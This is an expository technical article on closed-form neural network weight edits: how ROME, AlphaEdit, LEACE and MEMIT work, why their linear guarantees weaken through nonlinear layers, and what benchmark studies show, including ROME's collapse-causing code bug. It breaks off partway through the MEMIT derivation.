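# Closed-form weight edits and the limits of linear guarantees in nonlinear networks

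## What a closed-form edit promises, and what survives a nonlinear layer

A closed-form edit is a change to the weights or activations of a trained neural network that an explicit formula gives in one step. It solves one linear-algebra problem exactly, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights many thousands of times until the error looks low enough. Because the solution is exact, researchers can prove what the edit does to the matrix or vectors it changes. In language models, some of these edits replace a fact without retraining, so that the model gives Paris instead of Seattle as the location of the Space Needle. Others remove a concept such as gender from the model's internal vectors, either for fairness or to see how the model behaves without it. Related formulas remove concepts from image generators.

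The proofs cover linear operations, but an edit in the middle of a network passes through dozens of further nonlinear layers before it affects the output text. How much of the guarantee still holds there depends mainly on whether the edit left the edited layer's output exactly unchanged or changed it slightly.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector h, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers. Each layer then adds two things to that vector. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one token, leaving out the indices, as

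h′ = h + a + m.

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each token separately. Since layers only add to h, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. A final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

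The MLP consists of two matrices, A and W, with a nonlinear function between them:

k = σ(A γ(h + a)), and then m = W k.

The function γ normalizes the vector by rescaling it to a standard size. The activation function σ acts on each number separately. Its simplest version is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Most edits to facts change W and leave A unchanged. For each token, the vector k that enters W is the key, and the output W k is the value. The value is a sum of the columns of W, each weighted by the corresponding entry of k. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this view of the MLP as a key-value store.

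Much of the evidence for that reading comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Geva and colleagues sampled 160 hidden units from a 16-layer model with 4,096 units in each MLP, and gave human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each unit most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every unit, such as military text ending in "base" or "bases". In the paper's vocabulary, each unit has its own key, a row of A. Meng and colleagues treat the whole activation vector as one key, and the editing literature has followed them. One of the 2020 paper's findings favors the whole-vector view. An MLP's output usually blends hundreds of units, and in at least 68% of examples the word it ranked highest was not the top word of any single unit.

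### Least squares, null spaces and projections

Stack a set of keys as the columns of a matrix K, and the values they should produce as the columns of V. When there are more keys than each key has entries, usually no matrix W satisfies W K = V exactly. The method of least squares settles for the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖W K − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ, and hence W = V Kᵀ (K Kᵀ)⁻¹

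whenever K Kᵀ has an inverse. Nothing in this calculation repeats or searches, which is what "closed form" means. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at such an optimum for everything the model has stored, and then demand one extra equation for a new fact. The answer is their ROME update (Rank-One Model Editing). Training on next-word prediction gives no strong reason to expect W exactly at that optimum, but the extra equation holds either way.

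An edit changes the weight matrix from W to W + D, so the output for a key k changes by exactly D k. If D is a rank-one update, D = u wᵀ, this change is u multiplied by the inner product of w and k. A key orthogonal to w keeps its old output, and every other key's output shifts along u. The keys with D k = 0 form the null space of D.

An edit has no effect on a set of preserved keys K0 when they all lie in that null space, that is, when D K0 = 0. A projection matrix P can enforce this by removing from any vector its component in the span of the preserved keys (everything one can build by scaling and adding them) and keeping the rest. Then P K0 = 0, so D P K0 = 0 for any D. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds an editing method on this step.

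A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can preserve the listed keys and still damage others. If the preserved key is (1, 0), P keeps only the second coordinate. A new key (1, 1) is easy to edit, because the edit can act through that coordinate. A new key (3, 0) is a multiple of the preserved one, so no edit of the form D P can change its output. For a new key (1, 0.01), moving the output by 1 takes a weight of 100 on the second coordinate. This leaves the preserved key's output unchanged but moves the output of an unlisted key (0, 1) by 100.

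### Three promises about three different things

An insertion guarantee is the equation (W + D) k₁ = v₁, which means that the edited matrix maps a chosen key k₁ to a chosen value v₁. Editors find v₁ beforehand by using gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model predict the new fact, and no proof covers that search. The key is also an approximation. Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name, so the key and output for a real prompt differ somewhat from k₁ and v₁.

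A preservation guarantee is the equation (W + D) K0 = W K0. By linearity, it extends to any linear combination of the preserved keys, but not to other keys.

Concept erasure uses a different kind of guarantee, called linear guardedness. In *LEACE* (2023), activations X linearly guard a label Z if no predictor of the form b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Suppose that one coordinate x equals −1 or +1 with equal probability for texts about women, and 0 for texts about men. Both groups average zero, so a linear predictor trained on cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) cannot use x to reduce its expected loss. But two units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which separates the groups perfectly. A cut-off at x = 0.5 also classifies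 three quarters of a balanced sample correctly, which is consistent with the guarantee because the error rate is not a convex loss.

Insertion and preservation are claims about a matrix, guardedness is a claim about a representation (the distribution of vectors at one point in the network), and users care about behavior, the text that comes out. Proving a claim about one of these does not by itself prove a claim about another, although authors sometimes move between them quickly. Fang and colleagues prove the matrix equation for AlphaEdit, then write in their abstract that the edited model's output "remains unchanged when queried about the preserved knowledge". The step from the equation to the output holds under a condition that the equation alone does not supply.

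### When the edited layer's output stays exactly the same

If D k = 0 for the key at every token position of an input, the edit changes no later activation or output probability, whatever nonlinear functions the later layers contain.

The edit leaves the layers below it unchanged, along with the edited layer's attention and first matrix, so every position produces the same key k as before. At each position the MLP's output is (W + D) k = W k + D k = W k, so the residual stream leaving the layer is also the same. Everything above the edited layer is unchanged and receives the same vectors as before, so it returns the same result.

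The argument holds for any function F, however deep, even if F is discontinuous. It assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds. If an editor changes several layers, the same argument applies to each in turn, starting from the lowest, provided the condition holds at every edited layer. The argument is older than fact editing. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) uses a many-layer version in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and should not forget the early ones. *KUDA* (2026), a method for making language models forget, relies on the same argument to show that the whole model's output is unchanged when one layer's output is.

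The condition must hold at every token position because attention in the later layers carries information between positions. A change at an unimportant word in the middle of a prompt can therefore reach the last token and alter the answer. Each token the model generates adds a new key, and the condition must hold for that key too. A preserved key taken at a subject's name covers only one position. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) also note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee depends on the editor having found the right token and covers only one fixed sample of preserved knowledge.

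Exact zeros are also hard to obtain. Fang and colleagues estimate K0 from 100,000 subject–relation–object triplets drawn from Wikipedia. A key has only some thousands of entries, so a sample that large normally spans the whole space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) note in *BetaEdit* that K0 K0ᵀ typically has full rank. In that case only the zero vector is orthogonal to all preserved keys, and an exact projection would reduce every edit to zero. Practitioners therefore treat directions the sample barely uses as unused. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026), also from continual learning, explicitly adopts an approximate null space and aims for a bounded change on old inputs. With such a projection, D k is small but not exactly zero, so the theorem no longer applies.

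### When it changes a little

Call the small change δ, the collection of D k over all token positions. If F is differentiable at the original activations h, then

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + J δ,

where J is the Jacobian of the downstream layers, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each entry of h. The error in this approximation shrinks faster than δ does.

The effect of δ on the output therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. The output does not change to first order if δ points in a direction that J maps to zero, but even a tiny leak may change the answer if it points in the direction that J stretches most. J also depends on the input, so the same edit can be harmless for one prompt and harmful for another. Repeated edits to one matrix add up, so after n edits the change for a given key is (D₁ + … + Dₙ) k. If the leaks are equal in size, their sum grows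 in proportion to n when they all point the same way, and roughly with the square root of n when their directions are unrelated.

The standard way to get a bound that covers every input is to use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the rules for calculating or bounding it. The constant is the largest singular value for a matrix, 1 for ReLU, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a residual block, which adds a function's output to its input, the constant is at most 1 plus that function's constant.

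The product is useless as a certificate for large models. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17, which leaves 30 layers and 60 residual additions above the last edit. Even if every attention and MLP block had a constant of only 1, each addition could double a difference, and the bound would be 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸. To guarantee that the output moves by less than 0.1, an editor would have to keep the leak below 10⁻¹⁹, which is far smaller than the rounding error in the arithmetic these models use.

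In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while capping the weights to keep the Lipschitz bound finite and known. With a bound of 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, a second model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Yet the second model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests that real signals stay far from the worst case.

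Those models were built to have a bound, but standard attention has none that holds for all inputs, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved, because entries of its Jacobian grow with the spread of the other tokens' vectors, and nothing limits that spread. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the constant is finite if the inputs stay inside a ball of fixed radius, which is a fair assumption because a model has a finite vocabulary. The constants are still large, though. One local bound that Luo and colleagues list contains the factor n(n + 1) for a text of n tokens, which is about a million for a thousand tokens, before accounting for the weights.

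The bound is loose because it multiplies worst cases that do not occur together. For example, one layer might stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 10 and shrink the second by the same factor, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product rule gives a bound of 100, even though the two layers together leave every input unchanged.

### Damage that stays hidden and then appears

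The Jacobian describes behavior close to one input, and the Lipschitz bound describes the worst case over all inputs. The most important case for sequential editing falls between the two. For example, a single unit downstream of the edits might compute ReLU(y − 0.5), where y starts at 0 and each edit leaks 0.2 into it.

| Edits | y | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
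| 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first two edits don't change the output, and the third changes it by 0.1. The derivative at y = 0 is zero, so a first-order estimate made before editing predicts no harm from any number of edits. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the worst-case bound on the change is 0.2 after the first edit and 0.6 after the third. A tester who checked the output after two edits would call the method safe, then blame the third edit for the change, even though it is no larger than the others and all three contributed.

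A measurement at the edited matrix detects this earlier. Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as ‖(W + D) K0 − V0‖, where V0 = W K0 holds the outputs from before the edit. In the example, the corresponding quantity is y, which rises from the first edit on. But leakage does not always cause harm. With a threshold of 5 instead of 0.5, twenty-five such edits would have no effect downstream, and measurements at the edited matrix cannot show where the thresholds above it lie. Smooth activation functions such as GELU have a stretch that is only nearly flat, so in real models the effect begins more gradually than in the table.

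### How researchers score an edit: CounterFact and zsRE

Since neither theory nor a bound settles what an edit does to behavior, researchers test it. Two datasets dominate the literature.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits that are hard to make. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to insert, such as a new city for the Eiffel Tower, to which the model initially assigns a lower probability than the true one. Each record also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original true answer. For the Eiffel Tower, these might be about the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which the edited model should still place in Paris. Meng and colleagues chose similar subjects because their internal vectors are also similar, which makes a linear edit most likely to affect them unintentionally.

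The other dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers. Each record has a question whose answer is to be edited, a paraphrase produced by translating that question into another language and back, and an unrelated question.

| Metric | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | On the edited prompt, the new answer is more probable than the true one | On the edited question, the new answer ranks first |
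| Generalization | The same, on paraphrases | The same, on the paraphrase |
| Specificity | On neighborhood prompts, the true answer is more probable than the new one | On the unrelated question, the correct answer ranks first |

Specificity is the metric closest to a preservation guarantee, but it hardly detects damage on zsRE. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL scores 24.2% on zsRE specificity and that seven editing methods score between 23.2% and 24.9%. Plain fine-tuning of one layer lowers the score by only one point, but the same fine-tuning lowers specificity on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%. A good zsRE specificity score is therefore weak evidence that an edit left other knowledge unchanged.

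Papers also define specificity and efficacy differently. Suresh and Hariharan describe specificity as the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the prediction stays the same. An unedited model would then score 100%, but their unedited Llama 3 8B scores 89.48% on CounterFact and 31.89% on zsRE, so the figures must follow the definitions in the table. Liu and colleagues require the right answer to rank first on CounterFact as well. Under this stricter rule, the instruction-tuned version of the same model has about 22% specificity and 0.3% to 0.4% efficacy before editing, compared with 7.8% efficacy in the reproduction study. The two papers' CounterFact percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

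All three metrics apply a threshold, much like the ReLU unit. If the true answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.31 while the false one's rises to 0.30, CounterFact specificity does not change, but a slightly larger shift would flip the result. To catch such shifts, Meng and colleagues also reported the average gap between the two probabilities. After a single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the specificity score drops from 78.1% to 75.4%, about a thirtieth of its value, while the gap shrinks from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points, about a sixth. Fang and colleagues, and later Suresh and Hariharan, report only the thresholded scores in their main tables.

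## Changing one fact with a rank-one update (ROME)

ROME changes one fact by editing one weight matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues built it to test their account of where a language model stores facts, and they did not offer it as a practical method for large-scale use. Later editing methods build on it, including MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers.

### Deriving the update

Let K hold the layer's stored keys and V their values. The second moment of the keys, C = K Kᵀ, measures how strongly the keys use each direction. If the layer's weight matrix W is the least-squares solution for these pairs, then W C = V Kᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*, where k* is the key for the subject and v* is a value that encodes the new fact.

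The standard tool for a constraint of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, here a column vector Λ. The editor minimizes

½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k* − v*).

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives W′C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ. Subtracting W C = V Kᵀ leaves (W′ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, and so

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k* and set the result equal to v*:

Λ = (v* − W k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

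The numerator is the residual r, the difference between the layer's desired and current outputs for k*. The denominator is a single number, so the update to W has rank one.

The assumption that W was optimal matters little. If V is the layer's current output, V = W K, then W fits it perfectly and the same algebra gives the same update. Among all matrices that send k* to v*, ROME's therefore changes the current outputs on K the least, measured by total squared change. That total is ‖r‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), which is zero only if the layer already gave the right value, so ROME guarantees that the new fact is inserted but not that the outputs on K are preserved.

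For an arbitrary key k, the output changes by s(k) r, where

s(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k* / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

Every key receives some fraction of the edit. The formula guarantees that this fraction is 1 at k*. It should also be near 1 for other ways of naming the subject and near 0 for everything else, but the formula guarantees neither.

### A worked example

If W = I, C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1) and the residual is (0, 1), then v* = (1, 2). This C means that the squared size of the stored keys is four times as large along the first direction as along the second.

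Here C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ = (0, 0.8). The update is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8). After it is added, W maps (1, 1) to (1, 2), as required. The update changes the output for a key in the common direction, (1, 0), by 0.2 and the output for a key in the rare direction, (0, 1), by 0.8.

An edit that ignored C would split the change evenly, with rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Its total disturbance on the stored keys would be 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25, compared with 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8 for ROME. ROME's total is lower because it puts most of the change in a direction where the stored keys rarely point.

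Whether this trade-off is a good one depends on the sample used to estimate C. Meng and colleagues use 100,000 key vectors from Wikipedia articles, taken from all kinds of tokens, not only names. Multiplying C by a constant does not change the update, because the constant cancels. But a direction that is rare in Wikipedia may be common in program code, so an edit that does little damage on Wikipedia text may do much more on code.

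### Choosing the key and searching for the value

To decide which matrix to edit, Meng and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL with 1,000 facts that it completed correctly, then added noise to the vectors for the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal vectors to their clean values one at a time. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They therefore take the key at the subject's last token, and they edit the MLP in layer 18 of 48.

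According to the paper's appendix, k* is averaged over 20 random prefixes, not 50. The choice hardly matters, since the combined benchmark score stayed between 89.2 and 89.3 for every set of prefixes tested, but it fell to 86.1 with no prefixes.

ROME finds v* by gradient descent, and only the final matrix update is closed-form. The search substitutes candidate vectors for the MLP's output at the subject's last token. Its objective rewards the new answer and penalizes changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit moves it to Paris. Each step runs the prompt through all the nonlinear layers above the edit and backpropagates gradients through them. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

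ROME uses this search to account for the downstream layers. Testing candidate values on the real network is sensible, but the results are only known to hold for the prompts used in the search.

### What the equation leaves open

In a GPT-style model, a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a sentence begins with "The Eiffel Tower", the key at "Tower" is the same whether the rest is about the tower's city, color or architect. The edited W therefore produces the new value in all three cases, and the later layers must use it to change only the answer about the city.

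Using a different name for the subject changes the key. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the change with a normalized form of kᵀC⁻¹k* that equals 1 for the original key. In Llama 2, rewording the subject generally reduced this value to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting a long unrelated passage in front left it between 0.2 and 0.9.

The effect on behavior was large. For example, an edit that placed Slovenia in Antarctica could fail when the prompt said "Republic of Slovenia". Across 400 test facts, ROME made the new answer the model's top prediction in 100% of cases on the original prompt, 61% with reworded subjects and 90% after a long unrelated passage. But by the same measure, it scored only 64% on CounterFact's ordinary paraphrases. Rewording the rest of the prompt therefore hurt about as much as rewording the subject, so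 poor key matching may not be the whole explanation.

Yan and colleagues added a small trained network that moves the keys of reworded subjects closer to k*. This raised the success rate to 88% on rewordings seen in training and to about 76% on others, but the method is no longer a closed-form edit because the network has to be trained.

Keys of different subjects can also lie close together. In a search through some 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text, the closest match to "Michael Jordan" was a passage ending in "Kobe", another basketball player. C⁻¹ therefore fails to separate some subjects that a reader would want kept apart. The similarity scores are raw numbers, so we cannot tell from them what fraction of an edit to Jordan would reach Kobe Bryant.

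The third gap concerns reversed facts. A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" has its own key, at "Seattle", and the equation does not require s(k) to be large there. Meng and colleagues noted this and said that changing both directions takes two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) later tested the reverse direction systematically and found serious deficiencies in most existing methods.

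In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), transformers trained from scratch on synthetic relational data came to represent relations in a bilinear form, roughly as matrices that link the vectors of two entities. Edits carried over to the reverse fact in models with this structure but not in models without it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an update fitted to one key could fail to activate from the reverse query, even in models that fill in masked words in any order. The paper's method therefore installs keys from both sides of the statement, which is close to the two edits recommended in 2022.

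### The original results

In the original tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one for nearly every CounterFact prompt (efficacy) and for 96.4% of paraphrases (generalization), while lowering specificity by under three points. No other method did well on both generalization and specificity. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight may move, scored 70.3% for specificity but only 48.7% for generalization. MEND, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, scored 65.4% for generalization and 37.9% for specificity. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for generalization and 78.9% for specificity.

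The edited model's generated text was often impressive too. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which the edit had not mentioned. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's text with text from constrained fine-tuning, and they were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's more consistent with the new fact. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, an early sign of damage that did not show up in the automatic scores.

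### Prompts that mention the edited subject

CounterFact tests specificity with prompts about the edited subject's neighbors that don't name the subject itself. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that this omits the prompts on which an edited model is most likely to fail, which are those that mention the subject. After they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, it completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre.

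The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement in front of each neighborhood prompt. One test reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the model should still answer French. The table gives specificity after a single edit.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
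| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, presumably because the false answer has just appeared in the prompt. ROME's score of 0.14 on GPT-2 XL should therefore be compared with the unedited model's 0.52 on the same benchmark. The edits still lower the score by 38 points, compared with two points on the original CounterFact.

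The researchers added a second measure because specificity looks at only two possible answers. Neighborhood KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for all next tokens w before the edit, P(w), and after it, P′(w):

Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P′(w) ).

The divergence is zero when the edit changes nothing, and it captures side effects such as a higher probability for "Vatican" after an edit about Rome. On ordinary CounterFact prompts, ROME disturbed GPT-2 XL about a fifth as much as constrained fine-tuning did. When the edited statement came before the prompt, ROME's divergence rose about 22-fold, to more than three times that of fine-tuning.

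This failure arises at the subject's own key, not from leakage onto unrelated keys. When the prompt names the subject, the key at that position is close to k*, so the layer adds nearly all of r there, as the insertion guarantee implies. Attention in later layers then carries the change to the end of the prompt, where it affects the answer to a different question.

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced that route in GPT-J by copying activations from the edited model into the unedited one, six layers at a time. The edit lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points on prompts like those in CounterFact+. Copying attention outputs alone from the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points in the unedited model, even though the edit had changed no attention weights. After the edit, some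 attention heads focused on the edited subject at the expense of the rest of the prompt.

The reverse experiment supports this reading. When the team restored the edited model's old attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of prompt and by 90% on another.

One of their tests asked about other properties of the edited subject, such as the color of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location. GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one in 80% of cases before editing and in 12% after a ROME edit. Some drop is likely because questions about the same subject share a key and so retrieve the new value, but this drop is strikingly large. Wang and colleagues reduce it by penalizing changes in attention while computing the edit. In ROME, such a penalty can only affect the search for v*, because the matrix formula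 has no free choices.

### Single edits that destroy a model

Some ROME edits did far worse damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to ordinary text. A single edit pushed perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama 2 7B. The most damaged of these models scored zero or almost zero on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

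Such cases make up less than half a percent of the dataset for any one model, so they don't show up in averages. The usual checks on individual edits also missed them. After one edit about a product called Motion, GPT-2 XL still passed the test on unrelated knowledge, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored close to chance on a two-choice reasoning test. Another edit failed the same unrelated-knowledge test but left the model essentially unharmed.

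Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for a cause in the mathematics and found none. The fault was in the published code, which did not compute the published formula. Write k̄ for the key averaged over prefixes and kᵘ for the key of the bare prompt without a prefix. The derivation uses k̄ throughout, but the code mixed the two:

D = (v* − W kᵘ) (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ).

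Multiplying by kᵘ cancels the denominator, so (W + D) kᵘ = v* still holds. At the averaged key, where the equation was supposed to hold, the result is instead

(W + D) k̄ = W k̄ + ρ (v* − W kᵘ), with ρ = k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄ / k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ.

This equals v* if the two keys coincide, but not in general. The update is also no longer guaranteed to be the least disturbing one, because its row vector uses one key and the constraint uses the other. If kᵘ is nearly orthogonal to C⁻¹k̄, the denominator approaches zero and D becomes very large.

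Suppose we keep C = diag(4, 1) and k̄ = (1, 1) from the earlier example, but change the bare key to (4, −0.9) and choose v* = (4, 0.1) so that the residual is again (0, 1). The denominator is now 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the update has rows (0, 0) and (2.5, 10), which makes it 12.5 times as large as the original. The edited matrix maps the bare key exactly to v* and the averaged key to (1, 13.5).

Real collapses follow this pattern. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the denominator in GPT-2 XL averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model, while the numerator only about doubled. In nearly all the broken cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. A first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its key is very different from those of later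 tokens. Llama models put a start-of-text marker first, which normally protects them, but they also collapsed when the researchers removed it. The 21 Llama 2 cases are different because their subjects are names ending in a period, and nobody has explained them.

Using k̄ everywhere, a version that Gupta and colleagues call r-ROME, prevents the collapse. On the cases that had broken GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But most of the edits on those cases then failed, with an efficacy of 5.19%. With consistent keys, the bare prompt receives only the fraction k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ / k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄ of the edit, which is close to zero. The faulty code had divided by this near-zero number, which forced the edit through but caused the collapse. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts restored efficacy to 100%, although only 17% of paraphrases worked.

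The repair changes little for ordinary edits. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that it raised generalization from 96.3% to 99.1% and specificity from 75.8% to 80.6%. It helps most in sequential editing, where one bad update ruins the model for all later edits. After 5,000 edits in a row, efficacy was 97.9% with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code. Specificity still fell to 59.5% with r-ROME, so gradual damage continued even with the correct algebra.

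Neither a proof about the formula nor a test of the edited prompt alone could have caught this bug. The faulty update is almost guaranteed to pass that test because it satisfies the equation at the key that the bare prompt produces.

### Representation shattering

Even a correctly computed edit changes the outputs for many keys. At the edited layer, the difference between the outputs for entities i and j changes by (s(kᵢ) − s(kⱼ)) r. Unequal fractions of the edit therefore distort any relative arrangement of entities that the model relies on.

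Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in a setting where the arrangement is known. They invented 2,048 entities and placed them in three separate circular orders. Each fact stated which entity lay one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another. A two-layer transformer learned these facts from random walks between entities related in this way. It recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the circular order, and plots of its internal vectors showed a ring.

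The researchers then edited single facts with ROME. Correcting one fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered its accuracy on other facts by about 22 percentage points, including facts about circles that the edit did not involve. They also inserted false facts, and measured the distortion by comparing the table M of distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after:

R = ‖M_after − M_before‖ / ‖M_before‖.

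The table below gives the results for a circle that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Steps between old and new answer | R | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 |

Almost all the harm appears between one step and two. Across the corrective edits, the distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues see this as evidence that the distortion causes the loss, though they do not claim to prove it. A large update would produce both effects, so the correlation alone does not show that one causes the other.

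A typical ROME edit to a real language model lowers its CounterFact score by a few points, so the size of the damage here should not be generalized to such models. A two-layer network that packs 2,048 entities into shared rings is unusually fragile. Nishi and colleagues did see the ring of calendar months deform in Llama 3 8B, with reasoning scores falling as the false answers moved further from the true ones, but they used 36 MEMIT edits, not one ROME edit.

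### Single edits in ordinary question answering

Most of these studies looked for harm outside the edited fact. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the edit itself works when someone asks the model the question directly. They collected 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets and, where the model had been wrong, edited in the right answers one at a time. They used the repaired r-ROME instead of the original code.

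They attribute the high scores in earlier work mostly to teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the usual test feeds the model "Horacio" before asking for the next token, even if the model would have begun with another name. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. In the more realistic test, the model writes until it stops by itself, and another language model judges the reply.

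| Dataset | ROME on Llama 3 8B, usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.999 | 0.877 |
| zsRE | 0.996 | 0.820 |
| New questions | 0.987 | 0.691 |
| New questions, reworded | 0.865 | 0.570 |

On the new questions, ROME had the highest score of the five methods tried on Llama 3. Two newer ones, WISE and GRACE, dropped to 0.121 and 0.018, mainly because their models gave the right answer and then kept writing wrong things. ROME's search for v* has a related weakness, since its objective rewards the new answer directly after the prompt and has no term for anything the model writes after that.

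## Changing thousands of facts across several layers (MEMIT)

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that ROME worked well on GPT-J for 10 successive edits but was deteriorating by 32. The paper's alternative, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts in one update. It spreads the change across several layers and drops ROME's requirement that each new fact satisfy an equation exactly.

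### Deriving the update

Let the columns of K1 be the keys of the new facts, V1 the values they should produce, and R = V1 − W K1 the residuals. K0 again holds the preserved keys. For one layer, the editor minimizes

‖(W + D) K1 − V1‖² + a ‖D K0‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the change in the old outputs. The number a sets how much one matters relative to the other. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D (a K0 K0ᵀ + K1 K1ᵀ) = R K1ᵀ, and so

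D = R K1ᵀ (a K0 K0ᵀ + K1 K1ᵀ)⁻¹.

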